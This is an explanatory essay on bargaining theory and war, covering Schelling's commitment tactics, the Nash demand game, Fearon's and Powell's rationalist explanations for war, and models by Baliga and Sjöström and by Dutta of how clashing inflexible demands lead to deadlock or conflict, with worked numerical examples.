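# When two inflexibly committed agents meet: escalation, war and mutual ruin

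## What an inflexible commitment is and what can happen when two of them clash

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide something when each wants a larger share and all lose if they fail to agree. One of its older ideas is that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to compromise. If a seller knows that a buyer cannot pay more than a certain price, the seller has to choose between that price and no sale. The buyer has this advantage only as long as the seller is free to give way. If the seller has also committed to a higher price, neither can make the concession that would save the sale.

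Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes how two commitments can clash without anyone intending it. He imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer final, and everybody knows it. When two people bargain face to face, the first to name a figure and say the words wins, because the other can only take the offer or leave it, and is better off taking it. If they bargain by letter instead, a letter binds its writer when signed, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives, and may have signed one too by then. "There is then no sale; both are bound to incompatible positions," Schelling wrote.

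Figures from another of his examples show the size of the loss. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. Suppose the seller would accept any price from $16,000 up. The buyer signs a letter offering $16,000 and no more, but the seller has already posted a letter insisting on $19,000. The prize is what the parties have to divide, here the $4,000 between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest. A demand is the share of the prize that a party insists on. The buyer has demanded all $4,000 and the seller $3,000. Demands are incompatible when they add up to more than the prize, as these do at $7,000.

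The disagreement outcome is what each side gets if they make no deal. Here the seller keeps the house, the buyer keeps the money, and the $4,000 gain is lost. Economists call an outcome Pareto-inferior if another available outcome would have been better for at least one party and worse for none. The failed sale is Pareto-inferior because a sale at $17,500 would have left both better off. A lecture on bargaining from MIT OpenCourseWare puts strikes, lawsuits and wars in the same class of bargaining failures. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) applies these terms to two states that contest a territory. It sets the size of the prize to 1 and treats war as the disagreement outcome. Because fighting is costly, there are always divisions that both states would have preferred to war, known as the bargaining range.

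### What counts as a commitment

Schelling defined the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he thought of the idea in graduate school and then saw it used all the time during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

In his example, a house buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000 to him, so he will refuse it. The seller can confirm this by reading the terms of the bet. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer gains nothing by giving up his flexibility.

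A bluff looks the same as an inflexible commitment from the outside, but a bluffer can back down. For example, a buyer who says he won't pay more than $16,000, but would actually pay $20,000, can raise his offer if the seller refuses. Two bluffers with incompatible demands can therefore still reach a deal, unlike two parties who have really bound themselves.

A commitment also differs from a strong preference in that a committed person may have to walk away from a deal he would have liked, while a person with a strong preference walks away because the deal is bad for him. Schelling considered a buyer who likes a house because it is near his business, and who then moves the business so that the house is worth only $16,000 to him. His refusal to pay more is perfectly credible, but it doesn't help him, because he has destroyed the value he hoped to capture. Clashes between commitments therefore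 waste deals that the people involved would have liked, which clashes between preferences need not do.

A reputation for toughness is not itself a commitment, but it can be used to make one. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, reserves the word "pre-commitment" for an explicit choice to restrict one's own future actions, and leaves aside firmness that arises as a by-product of past conduct. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, likewise separate models in which a bargainer can choose to bind itself from models in which a bargainer is unsure whether the other is a committed type. A reputation is only what others believe about a party, and a party with a fearsome one may still be free to settle. But a party can also pledge its reputation. Schelling's example is a union that deals with many plants and arranges for any retreat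 at one of them to be highly visible at all the others, so that compromising at one would damage its reputation everywhere. This works only if both the opening demand and the final terms are public.

Schelling described a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can therefore release the person who made it. In the tactics described so far, by contrast, bargainers make their pledge to a third party, real or fictitious, and the opponent must have no power to release them from it. If two clashing parties had only made promises to each other, they could release each other and start again.

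An inflexible agent is one that will not or cannot revise its demand, whatever the other side does. A responsive agent adapts its demand to what it expects the other side to do. An agent can become inflexible by committing itself, but it can also be inflexible by nature. Schelling remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. When two inflexible agents meet, the result is the same whether they chose their rigidity or were born with it.

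### Degrees of irrevocability

Hardly any real commitment is as final as "cross my heart", and how firm one is depends on how much it would take to undo it. Schelling pointed out that even the bet on the house can be undone, because the seller can find the person the buyer bet with and offer them a modest sum to cancel it. If the buyer has bet with a great many people, buying them all off may cost too much.

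Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, built a model around that price. Two players each announce a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each player decides whether to stick to its own or accept what the other's demand leaves over. A player who backs down pays a cost that grows with the amount conceded. In the simplest version, with a prize of 100, the payoff from backing down while the other player sticks is

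(100 − the other's demand) − *k* × (sum of the two demands − 100),

where *k* measures how much each conceded unit hurts. If both stick, both get 0.

If both players demand 60 from a prize of 100, a player who backs down gets 40 but loses 20*k* for conceding. With *k* = 1 that leaves 20, which is better than nothing, so a player who is sure that the other will stick backs down. With *k* = 3 it leaves −20, so both stick and get nothing. Backing down is better than sticking only when *k* is below 2. The size of the demands also matters. If one player demands 90 instead and *k* stays at 1, the player who demanded 60 would get only 10 by backing down and lose 50 for conceding, while the player who demanded 90 would get 40 and also lose 50. Both now stick, even though *k* is still 1. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, concludes more generally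 that a greedy demand strengthens the opponent's commitment because it leaves the opponent so little to gain by backing down.

Dutta traces such costs to voters who punish a leader for backing down from a public demand, the risk that delegates will lose their jobs if they concede, and the loss of face. These costs can disappear when negotiators change the subject. Between 1985 and 1988, Canada and the United States negotiated over the waters of the Canadian Arctic archipelago. Canada publicly claimed sovereignty at an early round, and Canadian public opinion left its negotiators little room for compromise. In a later round, the negotiators removed this constraint by sidestepping the question of sovereignty.

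Commitments can also wear off over time. In the bargaining model in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), this happens at random moments, and bargainers can then commit themselves again. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the two sides start with incompatible offers and agree once either side's commitment wears off. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster.

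An absolute commitment goes further than these, because nothing can undo it. It is the limiting case of Dutta's model. As *k* grows without bound, backing down stops being an option and the model reduces to a much older and simpler game.

### The Nash demand game

The game goes back to the mathematician John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Two players name their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the prize, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get the disagreement outcome. There is no second round, so the players are in the same position as Schelling's letter writers, who each sign before reading what the other has signed.

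With a prize of 100 and a disagreement outcome of 0 for both, three pairs of demands are enough to see how it works.

| A demands | B demands | Total | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The players are equally rigid in every row. When they demand 60 and 40, or 50 and 50, they divide the whole prize. When both demand 60, their demands exceed the prize by 20 and they lose all 100. So rigidity does harm only when the two demands add up to more than the prize.

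This is hard for the players to avoid because every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its own demand alone. If A demands 60 and B demands 40, B would get nothing by asking for 41 and would get less by asking for 39. The same holds for a split as unequal as 15 and 85. Two players can therefore collide if each has a different sensible equilibrium in mind. There is also a ruinous equilibrium in which both demand all 100. If A insists on everything, B gets nothing whatever it demands, so B can't gain by asking for less, and the same is true of A.

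A responsive opponent poses no such danger. Suppose that two responsive agents would settle at 50 each. If one agent instead fixes its demand at 60 and lets a responsive opponent see it, the opponent does better to ask for 40 than to ask for more and get nothing. The inflexible agent then gets 60, which is 10 more than it would have got by being responsive. Against an opponent also fixed on 60, it gets 0, which is 40 less than it would have got by adapting. A greedier demand wins more from a responsive opponent, but it is compatible with fewer of the demands an inflexible opponent might have fixed.

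Schelling explained the advantage with a legal doctrine, the "last clear chance", which recognises that two people heading for an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different times. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the last clear chance to the other driver, who has to yield if he sees that the first can't stop. The tactic works because the other driver can still brake. If both have sped up past the point of stopping, neither can prevent the crash.

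In the laboratory, people exploit the advantage of commitment less than theory predicts. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants divided 12 euros. The proposer offered a division, and the responder accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a visible and irrevocable commitment to refuse anything below a certain amount. A purely self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer the 2 he could get anyway, but most responders demanded about half. In another version, both sides could commit at the same moment, which created the risk that their demands would be incompatible. Responders then kept even closer to an even split, and proposers also demanded half. In the later rounds, almost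 no money was lost to disagreement in either version, while refusals continued to lose money in the version without commitment.

Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern. The result is consistent with the bottom row of the table, where two immovable demands for half do no damage. It is weaker evidence about bargainers who disagree over what half would be, or who have much more than 12 euros at stake.

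When two inflexible demands cannot both be met, the outcome depends on how firm the commitments are and on what the parties have bound themselves to do. In a permanent deadlock, they never reach a deal and each side keeps what it had before, like the owner of the unsold house. In a war of attrition, both sides suffer losses while they wait, and the first to concede loses the prize to the other. The third possibility is that one or both sides carry out their threats, most gravely in war, and inflict the harm they had announced even though it no longer helps anybody.

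## Why war is a puzzle, and how unrevisable demands bear on it

War is costly for the winner as well as the loser. Two states that end a war with some division of territory would both have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand, without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. Both sides know in advance that fighting will be costly, so something must keep them from reaching a settlement that would avoid it.

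Fearon, a political scientist, set aside two familiar explanations of war: that leaders are irrational, and that they enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He thought both were important in practice, but he wanted to know whether war could break out between states that each act as a single rational agent. Many scholars thought such wars were easy to explain, because a state might value victory more than what it would lose in winning. Fearon replied that a peaceful deal could be worth even more. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies international conflict, calls the idea that war is a bargaining failure a new paradigm in international relations.

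### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, contest a prize of size 1. A's share is *x* and B's is 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. War also reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, measured on the same scale as the prize. A's expected payoff from fighting is therefore *p* − *a*, and B's is 1 − *p* − *b*.

A prefers a peaceful division if *x* is more than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as saying that *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both prefer peace whenever

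*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so there is always room for a deal if fighting is costly.

Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6, and that fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.10 of the prize and B's by 0.15. A can expect 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. These payoffs add up to only 0.75, because fighting destroys a quarter of the prize. Both sides would therefore do better than war under any settlement that gives A a share between 0.50 and 0.75.

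A state that would gain by fighting can still have a better reason to settle. If A now holds 0.40 and expects 0.50 from war, it would gain 0.10 by fighting. But B can offer A 0.50 and keep 0.50 itself, instead of the 0.25 that war would leave it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that when both sides know all the relevant facts, a state in B's position always prefers to make such an offer, however much it has to concede, because it keeps everything the war would have destroyed.

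The result rests on three assumptions. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of A winning, even if their estimates differ. They must not like gambling for its own sake. A leader who preferred an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half might fight anyway. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts there have been many, with Hitler a possible exception. The states must also be able to divide the prize as finely as they like.

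### Two demands inside the range

If A binds itself to a demand of 0.70 and B is still free to choose, B accepts the remaining 0.30, because war would give it only 0.25. If instead only B binds itself, to a demand of 0.45, A accepts the remaining 0.55, because war would give it only 0.50. Both demands lie inside the bargaining range.

Together, though, the two demands add up to 1.15. If neither side can revise its demand, they fight, and A can expect 0.50 and B 0.25. Either side would have got 0.05 more by accepting the other's terms in full.

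The bargaining range still exists. War is as costly as before, and a division of 0.60 and 0.40 would still leave both sides better off than fighting. The only change is that they can no longer agree to it. Fearon's question therefore applies to this war as much as to any other.

### Fearon's two mechanisms

Fearon argued that essentially two mechanisms can keep rational states from finding or accepting a deal in the range. One is that states have private information about their armies and their willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it.

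Suppose, for example, that A is unsure what war would cost B. A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the cost is 0.15 and a 30 percent chance that it is only 0.05. B would let A take 0.75 of the prize in the first case, but only 0.65 in the second. A can be sure of peace if it demands 0.65. If it demands 0.75, it has a 70 percent chance of getting that amount and a 30 percent chance of a war worth 0.50 to it, which averages 0.675. A therefore does better on average by demanding 0.75 and accepting a 30 percent risk of war.

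B could try to prevent this by telling A its true cost. But B would gain by claiming a low cost even if its cost were high, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proved that, unless A picks its demand at random, announcements that B can make at no loss to itself change neither the demand nor the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would not dare to do, such as mobilising its troops, which can itself make war more likely.

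In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia had a motive to exaggerate. Their secretary of state expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not tell the Russians this, because they would not have believed it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

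Powell doubts that private information explains every war. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, but by the time it went to war, it was more confident about them and had concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way. After a few years, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

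Fearon calls his other mechanism a commitment problem. The two sides know of a deal that both prefer to war, but at least one would later have reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it. His main example is a state whose rival is growing stronger.

Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 every year, and a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now. Receiving the whole prize every year forever is then worth 10. A would win a war this year with probability 0.6, or a war in any later year with probability 0.8. The winner takes the whole prize every year from then on. War reduces A's payoff by 1 and B's by 1.5, the same fractions of the total as before.

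If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1.5 = 2.5. If it waits, A will be strong enough next year to leave it only 0.05 a year. Even if A gave B the entire prize this year to keep the peace, B's total from waiting would be only 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, so B attacks. Both sides would have preferred a permanent division of 0.60 and 0.40, worth 6 to A and 4 to B, to a war worth 5 to A and 2.5 to B. But B knows that A would not keep to that division, because from next year A could get 7 by fighting. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect A to attack.

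The same difficulty can arise when striking first brings a large advantage, since each side is then tempted to break any deal with a surprise attack. It can also arise when the disputed territory would make its new owner stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the refusal led to the Winter War. One of Finland's main reasons was that it could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. Powell traces all three kinds of case to large and rapid shifts in power.

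### Indivisible goods

Fearon also considered indivisible prizes as an explanation for war, and found it logically sound but less convincing. If a prize can't be divided, there may be no possible settlement inside the bargaining range. For example, only one person can sit on a throne, and the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would become king of Spain.

Fearon replied that states can usually get around such obstacles. They can pay each other, settle several issues at once, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Nobody seems to have suggested that two candidates for the Spanish throne should rule in alternate years, but Fearon attributed this to custom and domestic politics. He thought the nature of the prize seldom explains why leaders fail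 to create a compromise.

Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. War over an indivisible territory is a kind of lottery. In the example, it gives A a 60 percent chance of the territory and B a 40 percent chance, but the losses from fighting reduce the value of those chances to 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B. Drawing lots with the same odds would avoid those losses and be worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. Both would therefore prefer drawing lots to war, even though neither can accept half the territory. But they lack a way to make the loser respect the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't take the case to court anyway. He concludes that there are two rationalist explanations for war, not three, and that indivisibility belongs with Fearon's commitment problems.

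Baliga and Sjöström accept the point about enforcement but add that pride or ideology can also rule out a coin toss. If a state would rather fight than let chance decide the fate of a sacred site, there may be no deal that both sides prefer to war.

### Two opposite meanings of "commitment problem"

Fearon uses "commitment problem" to mean that a state has too little power to commit. A would gain if it could bind itself today to modest demands next year, but it can't. The clash between demands of 0.70 and 0.45 comes from too much power to commit, because each side has bound itself to its demand and can't back down. In Schelling's terms, Fearon's states can't make each other binding promises, while the sides in this clash have made pledges that their opponents can't release them from.

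More power to commit can even solve Fearon's problem. He notes that if B could bind itself now to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to attack today. This works if A is still free to respond to B's pledge, but if A has meanwhile bound itself to demand 0.95 from next year on, the pledge only delays the war by a year.

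"Enforcement problem", a term Baliga and Sjöström also use, is a less confusing name for Fearon's mechanism. It lets the word "commitment" keep the meaning Schelling gave it.

### Are clashing demands a third cause of war?

The example suggests a third cause of war, because A and B fight even though only their two demands stand in the way of a deal. They agree on the odds of winning and know each other's costs. They could also trust each other to keep a deal, since power is not shifting and neither would gain by going to war over a division of 0.60 and 0.40. Baliga and Sjöström likewise find a positive probability of war in a model where both sides try to commit and neither has private information. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoǧlu, 2009) shows that public commitments can give a state bargaining leverage even when everyone already knows how determined it is, so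 they do more than reveal hidden resolve.

Fearon expects private information and indivisible issues to cause more trouble when the bargaining range is narrow, so a costlier war, which widens the range, should make peace easier. But when demands are fixed, a wider range also leaves more room for them to clash. At the original costs, A could demand at most 0.75 without making a free opponent fight, and B could demand at most 0.50. If both costs double, these limits rise to 0.90 and 0.60, and their sum exceeds the prize by 0.50 instead of 0.25. This does not prove that costlier wars are more likely, because parties with more to lose may also be more careful about binding themselves.

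Fearon and Powell both doubted a related explanation, that states fight simply because they fail to coordinate. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would go to war if both wanted peace and only needed to be sure of each other, since they could talk. Powell objected that such an explanation is weak unless it also shows why the players would end up in the bad equilibrium rather than a better one. Fearon's objection has less force here, because A and B want different peaceful outcomes. A could learn by talking that B wants 0.45, but would gain no reason to prefer that division to its own. Powell's objection still applies, so a full account has to explain why both sides would bind themselves.

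One way to argue that clashing demands reduce to Fearon's mechanisms is to treat them as a case of private information. If A had known that B was already bound to 0.45, it would have accepted 0.55 instead of binding itself to 0.70 and getting a war worth 0.50. So a rational A must have been unaware or unsure of B's commitment when it made its own. But Fearon's mechanism also requires a motive to misrepresent, and a party that has bound itself wants its opponent to know. Schelling's letter writers fail to make a sale because the post is slow, though neither has lied. Fearon's account fits better when the news arrives and the other side takes it for a bluff, as German leaders did with Russia's warnings. He also observed that in 1914 a few costly signals were enough "to commit both sides to war", so commitments can clash as a by-product of attempts to reveal resolve.

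The stronger argument treats the clash as an enforcement problem that arises before either side binds itself. At that point, both would gain from an agreement not to bind themselves. Suppose they make one and expect to settle at 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. A can then break the agreement, bind itself to demanding 0.70 and gain 0.10, provided that B keeps its word. B has a similar temptation, so neither can rely on the agreement unless someone enforces it. Baliga and Sjöström note that such an agreement would prevent the war in their model, but they assume it is impossible because binding oneself is part of bargaining itself.

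Powell makes the same argument about indivisible goods. Its weakness is that almost any loss two parties could have avoided by a binding agreement will count as an enforcement problem if one looks far enough back. Powell himself warns that the idea is of little use if it becomes a "catch-all label". The missing agreement explains why both sides remain free to bind themselves, but not why their demands turn out to be incompatible. There would have been no war if only one of them had bound itself, or if they had demanded 0.60 and 0.40.

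If A can accept nothing below 0.70 and B nothing below 0.45, no division is acceptable to both. The territory can still be physically divided, but the two sides are as unable to agree on a split as if it were an indivisible good, such as a throne. Fearon allowed that issues can become "effectively indivisible" in this way, for political rather than physical reasons. Powell also discusses work by Stacie Goddard, who argues that whether a territory seems indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it while they bargain.

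Powell's remedy for an indivisible good was a lottery. A and B could draw lots to decide whose demand prevails, with a 60 percent chance for A. A would then get 0.70 or 0.55, averaging 0.64, and B would get 0.30 or 0.45, averaging 0.36. Each would do better on average than by fighting. But if A has bound itself never to accept less than 0.70, it can't agree to a draw that might leave it with 0.55. Rival claimants to a throne are free to accept a lottery and lack only a way to enforce it, but two fully committed parties would fight even if a perfectly reliable court could enforce the result. A payment in some other form might still help if A's pledge covers only territory, but not if it covers the total value of the deal.

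War between parties that chose to bind themselves can be reduced to an enforcement problem, since a reliable enforcer could have prevented it, but only by acting before they were bound. The reduction fails for agents that were inflexible from the start, because they could never have agreed to stay flexible. Fearon's claim that there are essentially two mechanisms concerns rational states that can still choose what to accept. It does not cover two agents that can no longer revise their demands, and better information or stronger enforcement of treaties will not stop them from fighting.

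## Why both sides commit even though a clash would hurt both

Powell questions why two rational sides would both bind themselves when each can see that a clash would hurt it. Economists have answered with a model in which neither side knows beforehand whether its commitment will hold. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) first formalized Schelling's argument. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) added a small cost of trying to commit, and Baliga and Sjöström adapted the model to two states that may go to war.

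A commitment can fail because it is hard to predict how damaging it will be to back down. When the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, it left 15,000 troops there. Schelling observed that whether this was a Soviet or an American defeat depended more on how people interpreted it than on the troops' military value. On 30 September 2022, President Putin held a ceremony to claim four regions of Ukraine that Ukrainian forces still partly controlled. Baliga and Sjöström count this as a successful commitment only if giving up the claim afterwards would have been too damaging for him to consider.

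### What each side gains by trying

In the model, A and B each hold part of a territory. They simultaneously choose whether to leave the division as it is or to demand a larger share and try to commit to that demand, for example by moving soldiers into the disputed area. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If neither succeeds, the old division stays in place. If only one succeeds, the other side must accept the demand or fight. If both succeed, they go to war, because neither can retreat and the two demands add up to more than the territory.

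Suppose each side holds half the prize and would win a war with probability 0.5, and a war would do each side damage equal to 0.3 of the prize. Each can then expect 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from fighting. If only one side succeeds in committing, it can demand 0.8, since the other does no better by fighting than by accepting 0.2. Let *q* be 0.5.

If B holds back and A tries to commit, A is equally likely to get 0.8 or keep 0.5. That averages 0.65, 0.15 more than A would have had by holding back too.

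If B tries to commit and A holds back, A is equally likely to have to accept 0.2 or to keep 0.5, an average of 0.35. If A tries as well, four outcomes are equally likely. A gets 0.8 if only its own attempt succeeds, 0.2 if only B's does, an average of 0.2 from war if both do, and 0.5 if neither does. The overall average is 0.425, so A gains 0.075 on average by trying.

| A's expected payoff, before the cost of trying | B tries to commit | B holds back |
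|---|---|---|
| A tries to commit | 0.425 | 0.65 |
| A holds back | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The danger of war does not deter A from trying to commit, because B's demand leaves A only what it could expect from fighting. If B's attempt to commit succeeds, A can expect 0.2 whether it gives in or goes to war. Trying to commit therefore leaves A no worse off if B succeeds, and it wins A a large share if B fails.

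If trying costs less than 0.075, each side does better by trying, whatever the other does. So both try, and the probability of war is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each side then expects 0.425 minus the cost of trying, compared with 0.5 if both had held back. The drop from 0.5 to 0.425 comes from the 0.25 probability of a war that costs each side 0.3.

If trying to commit lowers a side's payoff by between 0.075 and 0.15, it is worthwhile only when the other side holds back. This is the game of chicken, in which one side can commit while the other gives way. Baliga and Sjöström call trying to commit Hawk and holding back Dove. If trying lowers the payoff by more than 0.15, neither side tries.

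In this model, any demand for more than half clashes with B's demand. If A asked for 0.6 instead of 0.8, war would be just as likely, and A would get less when B's attempt to commit failed. If A asked for more than 0.8, B would fight even if its own attempt had failed. Both sides therefore demand the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept.

Baliga and Sjöström see this kind of accident in the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. The French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts there to claim the land, but neither wanted war. Local commanders then acted in ways their governments had not foreseen, the two forces clashed, and neither side found it possible to back down.

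Occupying ground can also make a war easier to win, which makes committing more tempting. If only one side succeeds in committing, and this raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, it can demand 0.9, because the other side expects only 0.1 from fighting. The gain from trying to commit rises from 0.15 to 0.20 if the other side holds back, and from 0.075 to 0.125 if it also tries. A now also has a defensive reason to commit, since succeeding would deny B the military advantage. Baliga and Sjöström find that a large military advantage can change the game so that each side wants to commit only if it expects the other to.

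### When commitments never fail

If every attempt to commit is certain to succeed, A has no reason to try when B is sure to commit. A would get 0.2 either way, and the attempt itself would be a loss. If B is sure to hold back, A gains 0.3 by committing. So there are two equilibria in which one side commits and the other submits. The side that commits gets 0.8 in the example, or everything if disagreement would leave both sides with nothing.

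In another equilibrium, neither side can predict what the other will do. Suppose that trying to commit lowers a side's payoff by 0.01. A is indifferent between trying and holding back if B holds back one time in thirty, because a one-in-thirty chance of gaining 0.3 is worth exactly 0.01. If both sides commit twenty-nine times in thirty, the probability of war is about 0.93. The smaller the loss from trying to commit, the closer this probability gets to 1.

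A slight chance of failure removes the two peaceful equilibria if trying to commit lowers a side's payoff only slightly. With *q* = 0.95, trying against a side that also tries gains about 0.014 before subtracting that loss, because the other side's commitment might still fail. If the loss is 0.01, both sides try, and they go to war with probability 0.90. More reliable commitments make war more likely as long as both sides keep trying, but a smaller loss is then enough to make them stop.

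### Why a costlier war can be more likely

The more a war would hurt both sides, the wider the range of settlements both prefer to fighting, and the more a side can demand if it alone commits. Baliga and Sjöström show that this makes committing more attractive and so can make war more likely.

To see how the risk changes, they let each side's cost of trying be known only to that side, and a side then tries only if its cost is low enough. In the symmetric example, if the cost of trying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *m*, and war costs each side *w*, the probability that a side tries is

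*qw* / (*m* + *q*²*w*).

With *q* = 0.5, *m* = 0.2 and a war cost of 0.2, each side tries to commit 40 percent of the time, and the probability of war is 4 percent. Those figures rise to about 55 and about 7 percent at a war cost of 0.3, and to 67 and 11 percent at 0.4.

A 2016 draft of Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* links this effect to what strategists call the "stability-instability paradox". The version published in 2020 reports that raising the cost of conflict can make it either more or less likely. The effect also has a limit, because the formula above applies only if each side would rather fight than get nothing, which in the example means that war costs it less than 0.5. Beyond that point, a lone committer can already demand the whole prize, so a costlier war cannot raise its demand.

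The table below extends the example with *q* = 0.5 beyond that limit. Its figures follow arithmetically from the model's payoffs, but Baliga and Sjöström do not report them.

| Cost of war to each side | Expected payoff from war | Most a lone committer can demand | Gain from trying if the other holds back | Gain from trying if the other tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
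| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

Once war does more than 0.5 of damage to each side, fighting is worse than giving up the whole prize. A's attempt to commit then leaves it worse off if B also succeeds, because A ends up in a war when it could have given in and received 0. A gains less from trying to commit against a B that is also trying, and gains nothing when the damage to each side equals the value of the whole prize.

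When war costs each side more than the prize, the two sides no longer both try to commit for certain, even if trying is free. One may commit and take everything while the other holds back, or each may try some of the time. If war costs each side twice the prize, the equilibrium in which both sometimes try has each side trying half the time. The probability of war is then about 6 percent, instead of the 25 percent when both always try. The higher cost makes war less likely only because both sides weigh it before deciding whether to bind themselves. Two agents that are inflexible by nature never make that decision, so a higher cost doesn't make war between them less likely.

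### An agreement not to commit

A and B could keep an agreement not to commit only if an outsider enforced it, because each would be tempted to break it, as with the demands of 0.70 and 0.45. If each side would lose 0.3 from war and 0.01 from trying to commit, and *q* is 0.5, each has 0.50 when both keep the agreement. A side that breaks it while the other keeps it expects 0.64. If both break it, each expects 0.415, which is still better than the 0.35 a side would get by keeping it alone.

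Repeated bargaining may offer a substitute for an enforcer. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) analysed two players who divide a new surplus in every period. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did the last time there was no conflict, so each agreement sets the starting point for the next. Pei proved that if the players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs very little, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. In one of his constructions, once a player has obtained the whole surplus, both sides demand everything in nearly every later period, and because these committed demands clash, obtaining the whole surplus is worth little.

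Pei's result depends on past terms affecting future ones. He found that players never commit to anything less than the whole surplus if they bargain only once or if past agreements don't affect the starting point. The result also shows only that good equilibria exist, not that two players who begin with incompatible demands would reach one.

### Commitments that can be revoked at a price

Another objection is that real commitments are rarely final. A leader who has promised too much can usually back down if he is willing to accept the consequences, so perhaps both sides would rather do that than fight.

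If both sides know in advance what each would lose by backing down, they need not clash. In Dutta's model, a player who backs down loses *k* for every unit conceded. Dutta proved that in any equilibrium where the players don't choose at random, their demands add up to exactly the prize. If the demands exceeded the prize, at least one player would do better by claiming only what the other's demand left over. With a prize of 100 and *k* = 1 for both players, each demands between 33 and 67. If A's *k* rises to 3 while B's stays at 1, A gets between 60 and 80. A's higher penalty for backing down wins it a larger share, but nothing is wasted.

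The danger returns when players are uncertain how much they would lose by backing down. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) studied players who learn this only after making their demands, but before deciding whether to back down. His example is a dispute in India between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. When they stated their demands, nobody could be certain which way public opinion would swing. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare had enormous support, so he would have lost far more credibility by retreating than the government would, and the government backed down.

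Suppose that backing down costs each player either nothing or more than the whole prize. Dutta showed that disagreement is then always possible in equilibrium, and that it is unavoidable if the chance of the high cost is below one half. To see why it is unavoidable, suppose both players plan to demand half, and each has a 30 percent chance of facing the high cost. A then demands nearly everything instead. There is a 21 percent chance that only A faces the high cost, so B gives in and A gets almost the whole prize. There is a 70 percent chance that A can back down at no cost and accept the half that B didn't demand. In the remaining 9 percent of cases, neither can back down and both get nothing. A gets about 0.56 of the prize on average, which is better than half. If the chance of the high cost were 70 percent, the same demand would bring A only 0.36. Both players are therefore most tempted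 to overreach when commitments usually fail, because each expects the other's to fail.

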